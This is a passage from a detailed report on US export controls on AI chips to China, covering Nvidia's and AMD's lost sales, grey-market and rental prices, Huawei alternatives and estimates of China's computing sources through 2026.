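The halt to H20 sales in April 2025 left Nvidia with unsold stock and parts it had promised to buy, which cost it $4.5 billion, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue. Nvidia had expected to lose $5.5 billion, but it could reuse some of the materials. Nvidia later sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China, but few other buyers wanted a chip with deliberately reduced performance. After Washington let sales to China resume, Nvidia made only about $60 million from them.

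Nvidia had little more success selling the H200 in China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports. Nvidia took a further charge of $0.4 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year. A senior Commerce Department official said in July that deliveries had begun in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

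Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. But in November Colette Kress, the finance chief and, at the time, interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Wraight (2026) reports in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* that Nvidia's $130 billion revenue forecast for the following quarter excludes China. Its February and August forecasts had already left out AI chip sales there.

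Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $10,000 each, far below the usual price, those chips would have cost $6 billion, well above Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to date.

### AMD, memory makers and toolmakers

AMD lost a smaller business in the same way. In 2025 it took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market, and estimated that the licence requirement would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue that year, about 4% of the total revenue it eventually reported. By the last quarter of 2025 it was selling the MI308 in China again, with sales of about $390 million that quarter, and it reversed about $360 million of the charge.

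Samsung's operating profit fell by more than half in the second quarter of 2025, after the rush to ship high-bandwidth memory to China before the December 2024 rule took full effect. The company partly blamed American restrictions on selling AI chips to China, though it was also struggling to get Nvidia's approval for its newest memory. Micron's main loss in China came from Beijing's 2023 ban on its products in critical infrastructure, which was widely seen as retaliation. Mainland China still provided 12% of Micron's revenue in its 2025 financial year.

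Toolmakers sold more to China at first. The Dutch company ASML made 14% of its system sales there in 2022, 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024, before the share fell to 33% in 2025. Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, warned in October 2022 that the new controls would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion the following year. But China's share of its revenue rose from 26% in the year to June 2023 to 42% a year later, partly because sales elsewhere were falling. Chinese factories were stockpiling machines and expanding production of older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly did not restrict. Some of these sales would otherwise have come later, so the boom is weak evidence of what toolmakers will lose in the long run.

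American toolmakers also face foreign competitors that can sell tools that American firms cannot. A November 2024 report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that suppliers from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Israel and South Korea were winning new Chinese customers and getting more business from existing ones.

### The government's share of sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling H20 and MI308 chips in China in return for export licences. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging fees for export licences. The government did not publish a regulation setting out the terms. On Nvidia's $60 million of licensed H20 sales, 15% would have come to $9 million.

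For the H200, President Trump raised the share to 25% and the government collected it as an import tariff. The tariff applies because the chips must enter the United States for inspection on their way from Taiwan to China. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of this cost on to customers. If customs officials valued the chips at their selling price, the $2.4 billion of sales in the October quarter would have produced $600 million in tariffs.

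### How much profit did Nvidia lose?

When a company that can sell every chip it makes loses a customer, it sells the chips to someone else and loses only the difference in price. A company with spare capacity loses the whole profit on the sale.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose Chinese customers had kept their 19% share of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, and sales to everyone else had stayed the same. Nvidia would have earned about $47 billion from China, close to the $50 billion that Jensen Huang said the Chinese market could be worth. Actual revenue was $19.7 billion, so the apparent loss is about $27 billion. At Nvidia's recent gross margin of 75%, the loss of profit would be as follows:

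| Share of these chips that Nvidia sold elsewhere instead | Lost gross profit |
|---|---|
| None | $20 billion |
| Half | $10 billion |
| Nine-tenths | $2 billion |
| All | None |

Even the largest figure is only a seventh of the $141 billion in pre-tax profit that Nvidia made that year.

Nvidia's statements point towards the lower rows. In the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), executives said cloud companies were sold out and customers were fully using Nvidia chips going back several generations. The July 2026 quarterly report still mentions supply constraints. Nvidia then held $6.9 billion of finished goods, enough for less than four weeks at that quarter's rate of sales.

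The tariff makes selling to China even less attractive. If Nvidia earns its average margin on the H200, $100 of sales elsewhere produces $75 of gross profit, but $100 of sales in China produces $50 after a 25% tariff on the full price. While chips are scarce, Nvidia would make more money by using the same factory capacity and memory for customers elsewhere.

But Nvidia's sales also depend on whether customers can build data centres, and it reports that some lack the land, electricity or finance. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use, in return for near-exclusive use of its chips there. Still, Nvidia would have less reason to take on such a risk if it were certain of selling every chip. Chinese buyers with their own power and money might have added to its sales.

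### When chips are not scarce

In the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Nvidia had more chips than it could sell. In the quarter when the controls began, it took a $702 million inventory charge, mainly because of weak demand from Chinese data centres. A lost Chinese order was much closer to a complete loss then than it was later, because Nvidia had fewer other buyers for the chips.

Such conditions could return. Between April and July 2026, Nvidia increased its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion. If demand for AI falls before Nvidia uses these supplies and capacity, it will lack the Chinese customers who might have bought the surplus.

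Nvidia can redirect factory capacity before it makes a chip, but it cannot redirect a finished chip designed for one market, such as the H20. A change in the rules can therefore leave it with stock it cannot sell, even during a chip shortage.

Selling the same chip elsewhere also does not make up for customers who leave for good, and this year's revenue would not show that loss. Its size depends on how hard it is to switch chips and on whether Beijing would have let Chinese companies keep relying on Nvidia. Huang has argued that open models running mainly on competitors' hardware could reduce demand for Nvidia's products, and Nvidia warns investors of this in its quarterly report.

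### What happened to suppliers under earlier controls

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the most careful study of American suppliers. It examines what happened when the US government put a supplier's Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two related lists. The suppliers it covers had no AI boom to offset any losses. Its financial data end in 2022, so the results provide little evidence about the general chip controls of October that year.

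The researchers matched 732 listed Chinese organisations to a database of suppliers and customers. They compared affected American companies with others of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to the listed organisations. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. If the affected companies did worse than the comparison group only after the listing, the controls are the likely cause.

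| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price, relative to the expected return | Down 2.5% within 20 trading days |
| Market value of the average supplier | Down $857 million |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

The researchers multiplied the average loss by 156 suppliers to get a total of about $130 billion in market value. This total reflects investors' immediate judgement of future profits, and a few very large companies can dominate the average. The revenue and employment results are better evidence of actual harm.

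Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that suppliers replaced the lost business with new customers in the United States or allied countries. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships with Chinese companies. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared further controls, or that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one. Banks lent less to affected suppliers and charged them higher interest rates.

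The listed Chinese companies adjusted more easily. They found new Chinese suppliers, and foreign companies that already sold to them earned more revenue.

Nvidia's experience since 2022 has been very different, because demand for its chips outside China grew quickly. The study is a better guide to companies whose products are not in short supply, such as makers of specialised components. Its result on customers is also a warning about what could happen to AI chipmakers after the boom.

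Researchers have not yet produced a comparable estimate for the AI chip controls. The controls cover a few products from a few companies, so economists lack a good comparison group. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which broad restrictions on semiconductors could make the United States better off overall. A policy can therefore hurt suppliers and still benefit the country, though that result comes from a model, not observed effects.

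### Did lost sales reduce research?

Chip companies pay for research out of revenue, and industry groups argue that losing the Chinese market will leave the companies less to spend on it. In 2021 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that losing all Chinese customers would cost the American chip industry $54 billion to $124 billion in output and put $12 billion of research spending at risk. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated in 2025 that a complete break with China would cut the industry's research spending by about 24%.

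Both studies describe a much larger loss than the AI chip controls impose, because American companies still sell China many other chips. The studies also assume that research spending falls roughly in line with sales.

Nvidia's research spending has risen. According to Nvidia's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, research fell from 14.2% of revenue in the year to January 2024 to 9.9% and then 8.6% over the next two years. But revenue grew so fast that research spending rose from about $8.7 billion to $12.9 billion and then $18.6 billion. In the last of those years, it grew by $5.7 billion while Nvidia's Chinese revenue fell by $5.4 billion. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier.

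Nvidia could have afforded to spend more on research. It returned $41.1 billion to shareholders in the year to January 2026, more than twice what it spent on research, and another $28.1 billion in the quarter to October.

These figures show that lost Chinese revenue did not force Nvidia to cut research. Nvidia might still have spent more on research with a larger market, since companies invest according to the profits they expect as well as the cash they have. The industry's argument is also more plausible for toolmakers, which depend more on China and make far less profit than Nvidia. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers did not significantly reduce capital spending, but they did not report results for research, so their evidence here is only indirect.

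### Compliance costs

Suppliers rarely publish what they spend on following the rules. In his Senate statement, Huang listed a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls, but gave no costs. Nvidia's selling, general and administrative expenses provide a rough ceiling on what it spends on compliance staff. These expenses were $2.7 billion, or about 1.5% of revenue, in the six months to July 2026, and compliance staff can account for only part of that. The cost of engineers who design special chips for China or write tracking software would appear under research instead.

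Penalties can be larger than the cost of compliance. Applied Materials faced a $252 million penalty, and the design-software company Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. The threat of such penalties helps explain why suppliers in the New York Fed study also gave up Chinese customers they could legally sell to. Smaller companies have more reason to give up these customers, because checking a buyer's owners and intermediaries takes about as much work for a small order as for a large one.

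## What do buyers and users of AI chips pay?

Smuggled Nvidia chips became far more expensive in China during 2026. A server with eight B300s cost about 14% more there than in the United States in late 2025 and 82% more in April 2026. By November some sellers wanted five to six times the American price. The cost of renting chips rose much less, and it also rose in other countries. Users of Chinese AI services have run into usage limits and some price rises, but the services remain cheap.

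### Grey-market prices

Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025 gives both the manufacturer's price and the resale price for two deals. In one, the price of 4,800 chips rose from $180 million to $230 million on resale, a mark-up of 28%, or about $10,000 a chip. In the other, the price of about 2,000 chips rose from roughly $50 million to $103 million, a mark-up of 106%, or about $26,500 a chip. The mark-up was not all profit, because smugglers also have to pay intermediaries and sometimes lose a shipment.

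Prices for the B300 show how the mark-up has changed since then:

| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | more than 8 million yuan | about 2.1 |
| November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 |

The first two rows come from a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, which gives American prices of about $500,000 and later $550,000. The June price comes from *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* in Tom's Hardware. The same article also gives a lower American price of nearly $400,000, which would raise the June multiple to about 2.8. The last row comes from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. That figure is the top of a range,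 so typical buyers may have paid much less.

The Chinese price rose by 75% up to April and the American price by only 10%, so worldwide demand cannot explain most of the Chinese increase. Industry sources told Reuters that supply had dried up after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder in March. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. Published estimates of smuggling stop at the end of 2025, so these prices are the best available sign that enforcement has since reduced the supply.

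Beijing added to the shortage by telling customs officers to block the H200s that Washington had approved. Chinese demand was also growing quickly. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen reported that use of their models in February and March was as much as six or seven times the December level.

Buyers who could not get a B300 turned to older and weaker chips, which also became more expensive. The price of servers with the A100, a chip from 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in about half a year.

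### Renting in China

Renting AI chips used to be cheaper in China than in the United States. In 2024, small Chinese providers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with $10 in the United States, according to a Financial Times report cited in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. This counted against the prediction that controls would make computing more expensive in China, at least for the A100, which was sold openly there until 2022.

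By June 2026, Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones, according to another Financial Times survey. The table shows hourly prices per chip, converted from monthly rents for eight-chip servers assuming a 30-day month.

| Server | Monthly rent in yuan | Yuan per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910B2 | 13,500 to 15,000 | 2.3 to 2.6 |
| Nvidia H100, April 2026 | 80,000 to 90,000 | 13.9 to 15.6 |
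| Nvidia H100, Beijing area, November 2026 | 96,000 | 16.7 |
| Nvidia H200, 2026 | 140,000 | 24.3 |
| Nvidia B300, April 2026 | up to 190,000 | up to 33.0 |

The April H100 rents come from TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* and equal about $2.00 to $2.20 an hour at 7 yuan to the dollar. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 an hour in March, up from $1.70 the previous October. So in spring 2026 Chinese customers were still paying slightly less to rent H100s than customers elsewhere, and their rents had risen no faster.

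Rents in China may have risen faster since. 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026) reports that the monthly rent of an H100 server around Beijing rose by 48% between June and November, from 65,000 yuan to 96,000. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that spot rents for the newer B200 rose by 28% over roughly the same period, and those for the H100 rose by less. But 中财网's article promotes shares in rental companies. Its June figure is also well below TrendForce's for April, so the two figures may cover different contracts.

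Rents also limit what a rental company can sensibly pay for a smuggled server. A company that bought a B300 server for 4 million yuan and rented it out for 190,000 yuan a month would recover the price in 21 months, before electricity and other costs. At 7 million yuan, it would need 37 months. If it paid $3.4 million and charged the international rent of about $7.19 per chip per hour in late November, it would need almost seven years. Only a buyer with an urgent need for its own machines has much reason to pay that price. One Shenzhen seller said Russians and Iranians, as well as Chinese buyers, bought Nvidia chips there, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*.

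### Prices outside China after the November rule

The November 2026 rule on rented chips made Nvidia's chips slightly cheaper outside China, while they were scarcer than ever inside it. Data centres in Asia that had expected Chinese customers began offering their computing power to American ones, and sellers offered thousands of B300s for resale. The hourly rent of a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*).

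The fall was small compared with the earlier rise, since the same chip had rented for $4.55 a year before. Nvidia told investors in November that customers renewing contracts for its older Hopper chips were paying up to twice the previous price (张, *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX was trying to rent chips, said that only clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper and that rents for large, fast-connected clusters were still rising sharply (金融界, *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系*, 2026).

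### A smuggled B300 or a Huawei Ascend?

A Chinese company can compare a smuggled Nvidia chip with a legal Huawei one by working out how much performance each dollar buys. Epoch AI did this for the B300, at about $40,000, and the Ascend 950DT. Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT, so Epoch AI assumed $20,000. Speeds are in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations a second, using 4-bit numbers:

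B300: 13,500 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 0.34 TFLOPS per dollar
950DT: 2,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.10 TFLOPS per dollar

On arithmetic speed alone, the B300 stays the better buy until its price reaches 13,500 ÷ 0.10 = $135,000, about 3.4 times the list price. But the B300 can read 8,000 gigabytes a second from memory and the Ascend 950DT 4,000, so at these prices both provide 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar. Any mark-up on the B300 therefore makes the Ascend better value by this measure.

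Applying the grey-market multiples to the chip's list price gives:

| Chip and price | TFLOPS per dollar | Gigabytes a second per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| B300 at list price | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| B300 at 1.8 times list (April 2026) | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| B300 at 2.1 times list (June 2026) | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| B300 at 5.5 times list (highest prices, November 2026) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Ascend 950DT at $20,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

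Until the summer, a smuggled B300 still cost less than an Ascend for the same amount of computation. At the highest November prices, the Ascend was cheaper by both measures.

Which measure matters depends on the work. For each new token of an answer, a chip has to read the part of the model it is using from memory. If that part has 40 billion parameters stored at one byte each, a B300 can read it 200 times a second and a 950DT 100 times, which limits a single user's answer to that many tokens a second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the B300 would be using roughly 0.1% of its arithmetic speed. Operators answer many users at once to share each reading of the model, but memory often still limits text generation.

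Training a model and processing long prompts both handle thousands of tokens at once, so their speed depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. A company that mainly trains models therefore has more reason to buy smuggled chips than one that mainly runs chatbots, which has more reason to buy from Huawei.

The break-even price also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Developers usually train models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the B300 is about five times as fast as the 950DT instead of nearly seven, which lowers the break-even price to about 2.5 times the list price.

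### What the calculation leaves out

- **Software:** Epoch AI expects Nvidia's more mature software to get more of the rated speed out of a chip. If an Ascend achieved only three-quarters as much of its rated speed as a B300, the break-even multiple for 4-bit arithmetic would rise from 3.4 to 4.5. The cost of rewriting a model's code for Huawei's chips would come on top.
- **Electricity:** A B300 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it all year costs about $1,000, which is little beside the purchase price.
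- **Repairs:** Nvidia does not service smuggled chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days, a rate of about 6% of the chips a year. Independent workshops in Shenzhen repair Nvidia chips for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each, Reuters reported in July 2025.
- **Legal risk:** Many Chinese technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear American sanctions. They can rent from a smaller company that takes the risk, but the rent will reflect it.
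- **Scarcity:** A good price is no use if the seller has no stock, and Huawei cannot meet demand.

Huawei's 910B has about a third of an H100's arithmetic speed but rents for about a sixth of the price, so each unit of arithmetic costs about half as much. Operators still struggle to find customers for 910B2 servers, according to SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma*, and this weak demand gives some idea of how much the software and the work of switching matter. Older Huawei chips can be in surplus even during a general shortage of AI chips.

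Customers also seem willing to pay for faster memory. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, but its memory is about 43% faster. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* reports a rent 46% above the November rent for an H100 server. The quotes may come from different months and cities, so the similarity between the two percentages could be a coincidence.

### What Chinese AI companies say about shortages

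Chinese companies have complained more about chip shortages than about chip prices. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. It was giving its own products priority over its cloud customers. Alibaba's Wu Yongming said the same month that the company could not add servers as fast as orders were growing.

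Smaller developers have rationed their services. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for access to its models for almost three weeks in February 2025, citing a lack of server capacity. In January 2026 Zhipu cut daily sales of its subscription for programmers by four-fifths, and the following month it raised the price by at least 30%. DeepSeek's trouble training on Ascend chips in 2025 also delayed its next model, according to the Financial Times.

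Export controls are not the only cause, because American companies have also run short of chips. OpenAI limited image generation in March 2025 when demand overwhelmed its chips, and Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits that summer. But a rich American company can order more of Nvidia's best chips and wait, while Tencent cannot legally import them.

### Cloud prices and subsidies

Some of the higher costs have reached cloud customers. In April 2026 Alibaba Cloud raised its prices for AI computing by 5% to 34%, including for servers with its own Zhenwu chips. Tencent Cloud followed with a 5% increase in May, while JD Cloud promised to keep the prices of its main products unchanged. TrendForce reports that higher prices for memory and other components also contributed. Outside China, Amazon made a similar increase in January 2026, raising the price of reserving some Nvidia chips by about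 15%.

People who pay for finished AI models have been affected less. 中财网 puts the average price of Chinese models at 13.46 yuan (about $2) per million tokens, less than an eighth of the price overseas. Chinese prices are low because of competition and because many of the models are cheap to run. But price per token is an incomplete measure, since a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. The centre has an interest in promoting American AI, but its comparison is closer to what customers pay for because it takes results into account.

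Chinese taxpayers bear part of the cost, through subsidies that make domestic chips more attractive to buyers but no cheaper for the country to produce or run. In 2025 Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia began cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips, the Financial Times reported. Chinese chips need 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same number of tokens. At half price, that electricity would cost 25% to 35% less than an H20's at the normal rate. Cities also give AI companies vouchers that pay part of their computing bills, and Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for these vouchers in 2025.

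### How far behind are Chinese models?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Prices do not reflect this disadvantage for users.

Chip shortages are one likely reason. Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American laboratories could devote far more to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

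The gap is nevertheless a poor measure of the controls' effect. Chinese developers can learn from American research and from American models' outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs for training. This copying may partly explain a short gap, and a long gap could have causes other than chips, such as less funding.

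### Did scarcity make Chinese models more efficient?

The best evidence that chip restrictions changed how developers train models comes from DeepSeek's V3. The company trained it on H800s, restricted chips whose links carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900. In response to that limit, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing communication. They also limited how many machines each token could be sent to, so that less data had to travel.

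DeepSeek-V3's main training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained on H100s, chips with about the same arithmetic speed as DeepSeek's. V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion.

But setting aside 20 units left about 15% of each chip unavailable for the model's own arithmetic. This part of the design compensated for slow links, and a company with faster links would not have needed it. The largest saving came from activating only part of the model, a technique that Google had used in very large language models by 2021, before the controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs. Amodei supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, but costs were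 also falling quickly in the United States.

In a second example, Alibaba researchers described a system in October 2025 called Aegaeon, which lets several models share a chip. In a test lasting more than three months, it cut the number of H20s needed to serve dozens of models from 1,192 to 213. The reduction was so large because many of the models had few users. Before the change, nearly 18% of the chips in one Alibaba service handled only 1.35% of the requests. A company short of chips has a strong reason to fix such waste, though any cloud company would save money by doing so.

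DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated in July 2024 that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign laboratories to get the same result. He said that the chip embargo, not money, was DeepSeek's main problem. Scarcity probably pushed engineers to find particular ways to save computing power. It also left them able to run fewer experiments, and American companies can read DeepSeek's published methods and apply them to many more chips.

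### Costs for buyers in other countries

Buyers outside China mainly face delays. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of American export licence applications, for AI chips and many other goods, were stuck at the Commerce Department. The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced an agreement on AI chips in May 2025, but the Emirati company G42 did not receive approval for its own purchase until November.

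South-East Asian buyers now face a similar wait. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia told partners including Dell and Super Micro that it was temporarily suspending server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). New B300 orders already took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. At late November's chip rental prices, an operator with a finished building loses about $5 million in revenue for every 1,000 B300s that arrive a month late.

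Financing has become harder as well. Yicai Global reports that lenders delayed a loan extension for a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese customers. American-owned competitors are exempt, which gives them an advantage unrelated to how well they run a data centre. Garcia Herrero (2026) adds in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that foundries such as TSMC and Samsung now need a licence to make advanced chips designed in the four South-East Asian countries. The rule could therefore also slow new chip designers outside China.

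### Do American buyers get more chips?

While supply is short, every chip that Nvidia does not sell to a Chinese company is available to someone else. The offers from Asian data centres in November 2026 and the fall in B300 rental prices suggest that American customers gained from the new rule.

The gain is unlikely to last long. Chinese companies rented roughly a million H100e abroad in spring 2026, equal to about 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The world's computing power doubles every seven months, so if they gave up all of this capacity, other customers would gain about as much as the world adds in two weeks. Some of these chips are also in small clusters that do not suit training a large model.

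In the long run, fewer sales to China do not leave an equal number of extra chips for American customers, because Nvidia can adjust its orders to expected demand. If it could sell freely to China, it might reserve more factory capacity and memory. It has less room to do so when TSMC and the memory makers are already producing as much as they can, so American customers benefit most from the controls during a shortage. That is also when each additional chip is worth most to the Chinese companies that cannot buy it.

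## Did the controls cause these changes?

The controls caused the smuggling, since nobody needs to smuggle chips they can buy legally. Their effect on Chinese chip designers is harder to isolate, because the Chinese government had other reasons to support those companies. Since mid-2025 it has also kept out Nvidia chips that the US was willing to allow.

### How large is each response?

ChinaTalk divided the computing power available to Chinese companies in April 2026 according to how they obtained it:

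| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 instead would put smuggled chips ahead of legal imports but behind Chinese chips. Epoch AI's range runs from 290,000, which would make smuggling the smallest source, to 1.6 million, which would make it the largest.

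The legal imports row is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose accounts give a good idea of their Chinese sales. Nvidia's A100, A800, H800 and H20 provide about 441,000 H100e, half of it from the H20. AMD adds about 22,000, nearly all from 32,500 MI308X chips. ChinaTalk left out Google's and Amazon's chips, which those companies use in their own data centres, and found no confirmed Chinese buyer for Intel's. It did not subtract chips that have worn out.

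The row for Chinese designers mixes domestic substitution with evasion of the controls, even within a single product. It includes 650,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, equivalent to 499,000 H100e, and Huawei obtained enough TSMC dies through a front company to make all of them. In the extreme case that every 910C in the count contains those dies, chips that depended on evading the controls provide about 951,000 H100e, and the remaining Chinese chips provide only 405,000.

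ChinaTalk's separate estimate of demand was also 2.8 million H100e, but the match is weak support for that figure. The estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100e and assumes that Chinese companies use 20% of their total capacity. If they used 30%, the estimate would be 1.9 million.

### New chips in 2026

These totals have built up since 2020, so they say little about where new chips come from. Erich Grunewald, a co-author of CNAS's smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that is about 800,000 H100e:

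| Source of new chips in 2026 | Forecast share | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 60% | 480,000 |
| Huawei Ascends made in China | 25% | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through proxies | 15% | 120,000 |

The forecast leaves out rented chips. Legal imports were near the bottom of ChinaTalk's totals, but the forecast ranks them first because Washington had just agreed to allow sales of a much faster chip.

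This year has not matched the forecast. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October, equal to about 100,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 each, and it sold far fewer before that. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is about 880,000 H100 equivalents, more than four times the forecast. Grunewald expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to hold Huawei back, but Epoch AI's total includes many chips that use slower memory. Chinese chips have therefore probably been the largest source of new computing power inside China this year. This is largely because so few H200s arrived, and American rules do not explain that shortfall.

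### The H20: sold, banned and allowed again

Sales of the H20, a slower chip that was legal to sell to China, provide the best evidence of how buyers respond to a change in the rules. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on it between early 2024 and April 2025, but smuggling still grew. Smugglers brought in the equivalent of an estimated 159,000 H100 chips during 2024, so the H20 did not satisfy buyers who wanted faster chips.

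In roughly the three months after the United States stopped H20 sales to China, smugglers brought in chips equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's conversion of the Financial Times's figure. Legal H20 sales had averaged the equivalent of about 45,000 H100s a quarter, so the smuggled chips roughly made up for the lost arithmetic speed. They replaced much less of the capacity to run models, which depends more on memory speed. About 24,000 smuggled chips took the place of 300,000 H20s a quarter, and even if each had twice the H20's memory speed, together they provided only about a sixth of the H20s' total.

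Other factors may also have caused these changes. Nvidia's much faster B200 was becoming widely available that spring, and the alleged Super Micro scheme had been running since 2024. DeepSeek's success in January had also increased Chinese demand for computing. Epoch AI's yearly totals can't be used to separate these causes, because Epoch AI assumed in its model of the resale market that the ban made very large sellers more likely. It raised the model's upper limit on a reseller's sales from 12,000 chips a year to 40,000 for those months.

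Domestic sales rose too. IDC's figures imply that Huawei shipped just over 300,000 AI chips in the first half of 2025 and about 510,000 in the second. But Huawei had bought its TSMC dies in 2024, and China had stockpiled most of the foreign memory by the end of that year. The ban may have guaranteed buyers for those chips, but it cannot be why Huawei had the parts to make them.

In July 2025 the US government reversed its ban on H20 sales to China. Epoch AI tentatively reports that demand for grey-market chips seemed to fall at first, as one would expect if the ban had been driving some of it. But the test was short, because China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that month over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Epoch AI does not know whether the grey market recovered once it became clear that legal sales would not resume. Huawei's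 shipments stayed high, but its customers did not have a free choice between an Ascend and an H20.

### The H200: approved in Washington, held in Hong Kong

The second reversal covered the much faster H200. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July 2026 that shipments so far were "trivial". American officials do not seem to have caused most of the delay. Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

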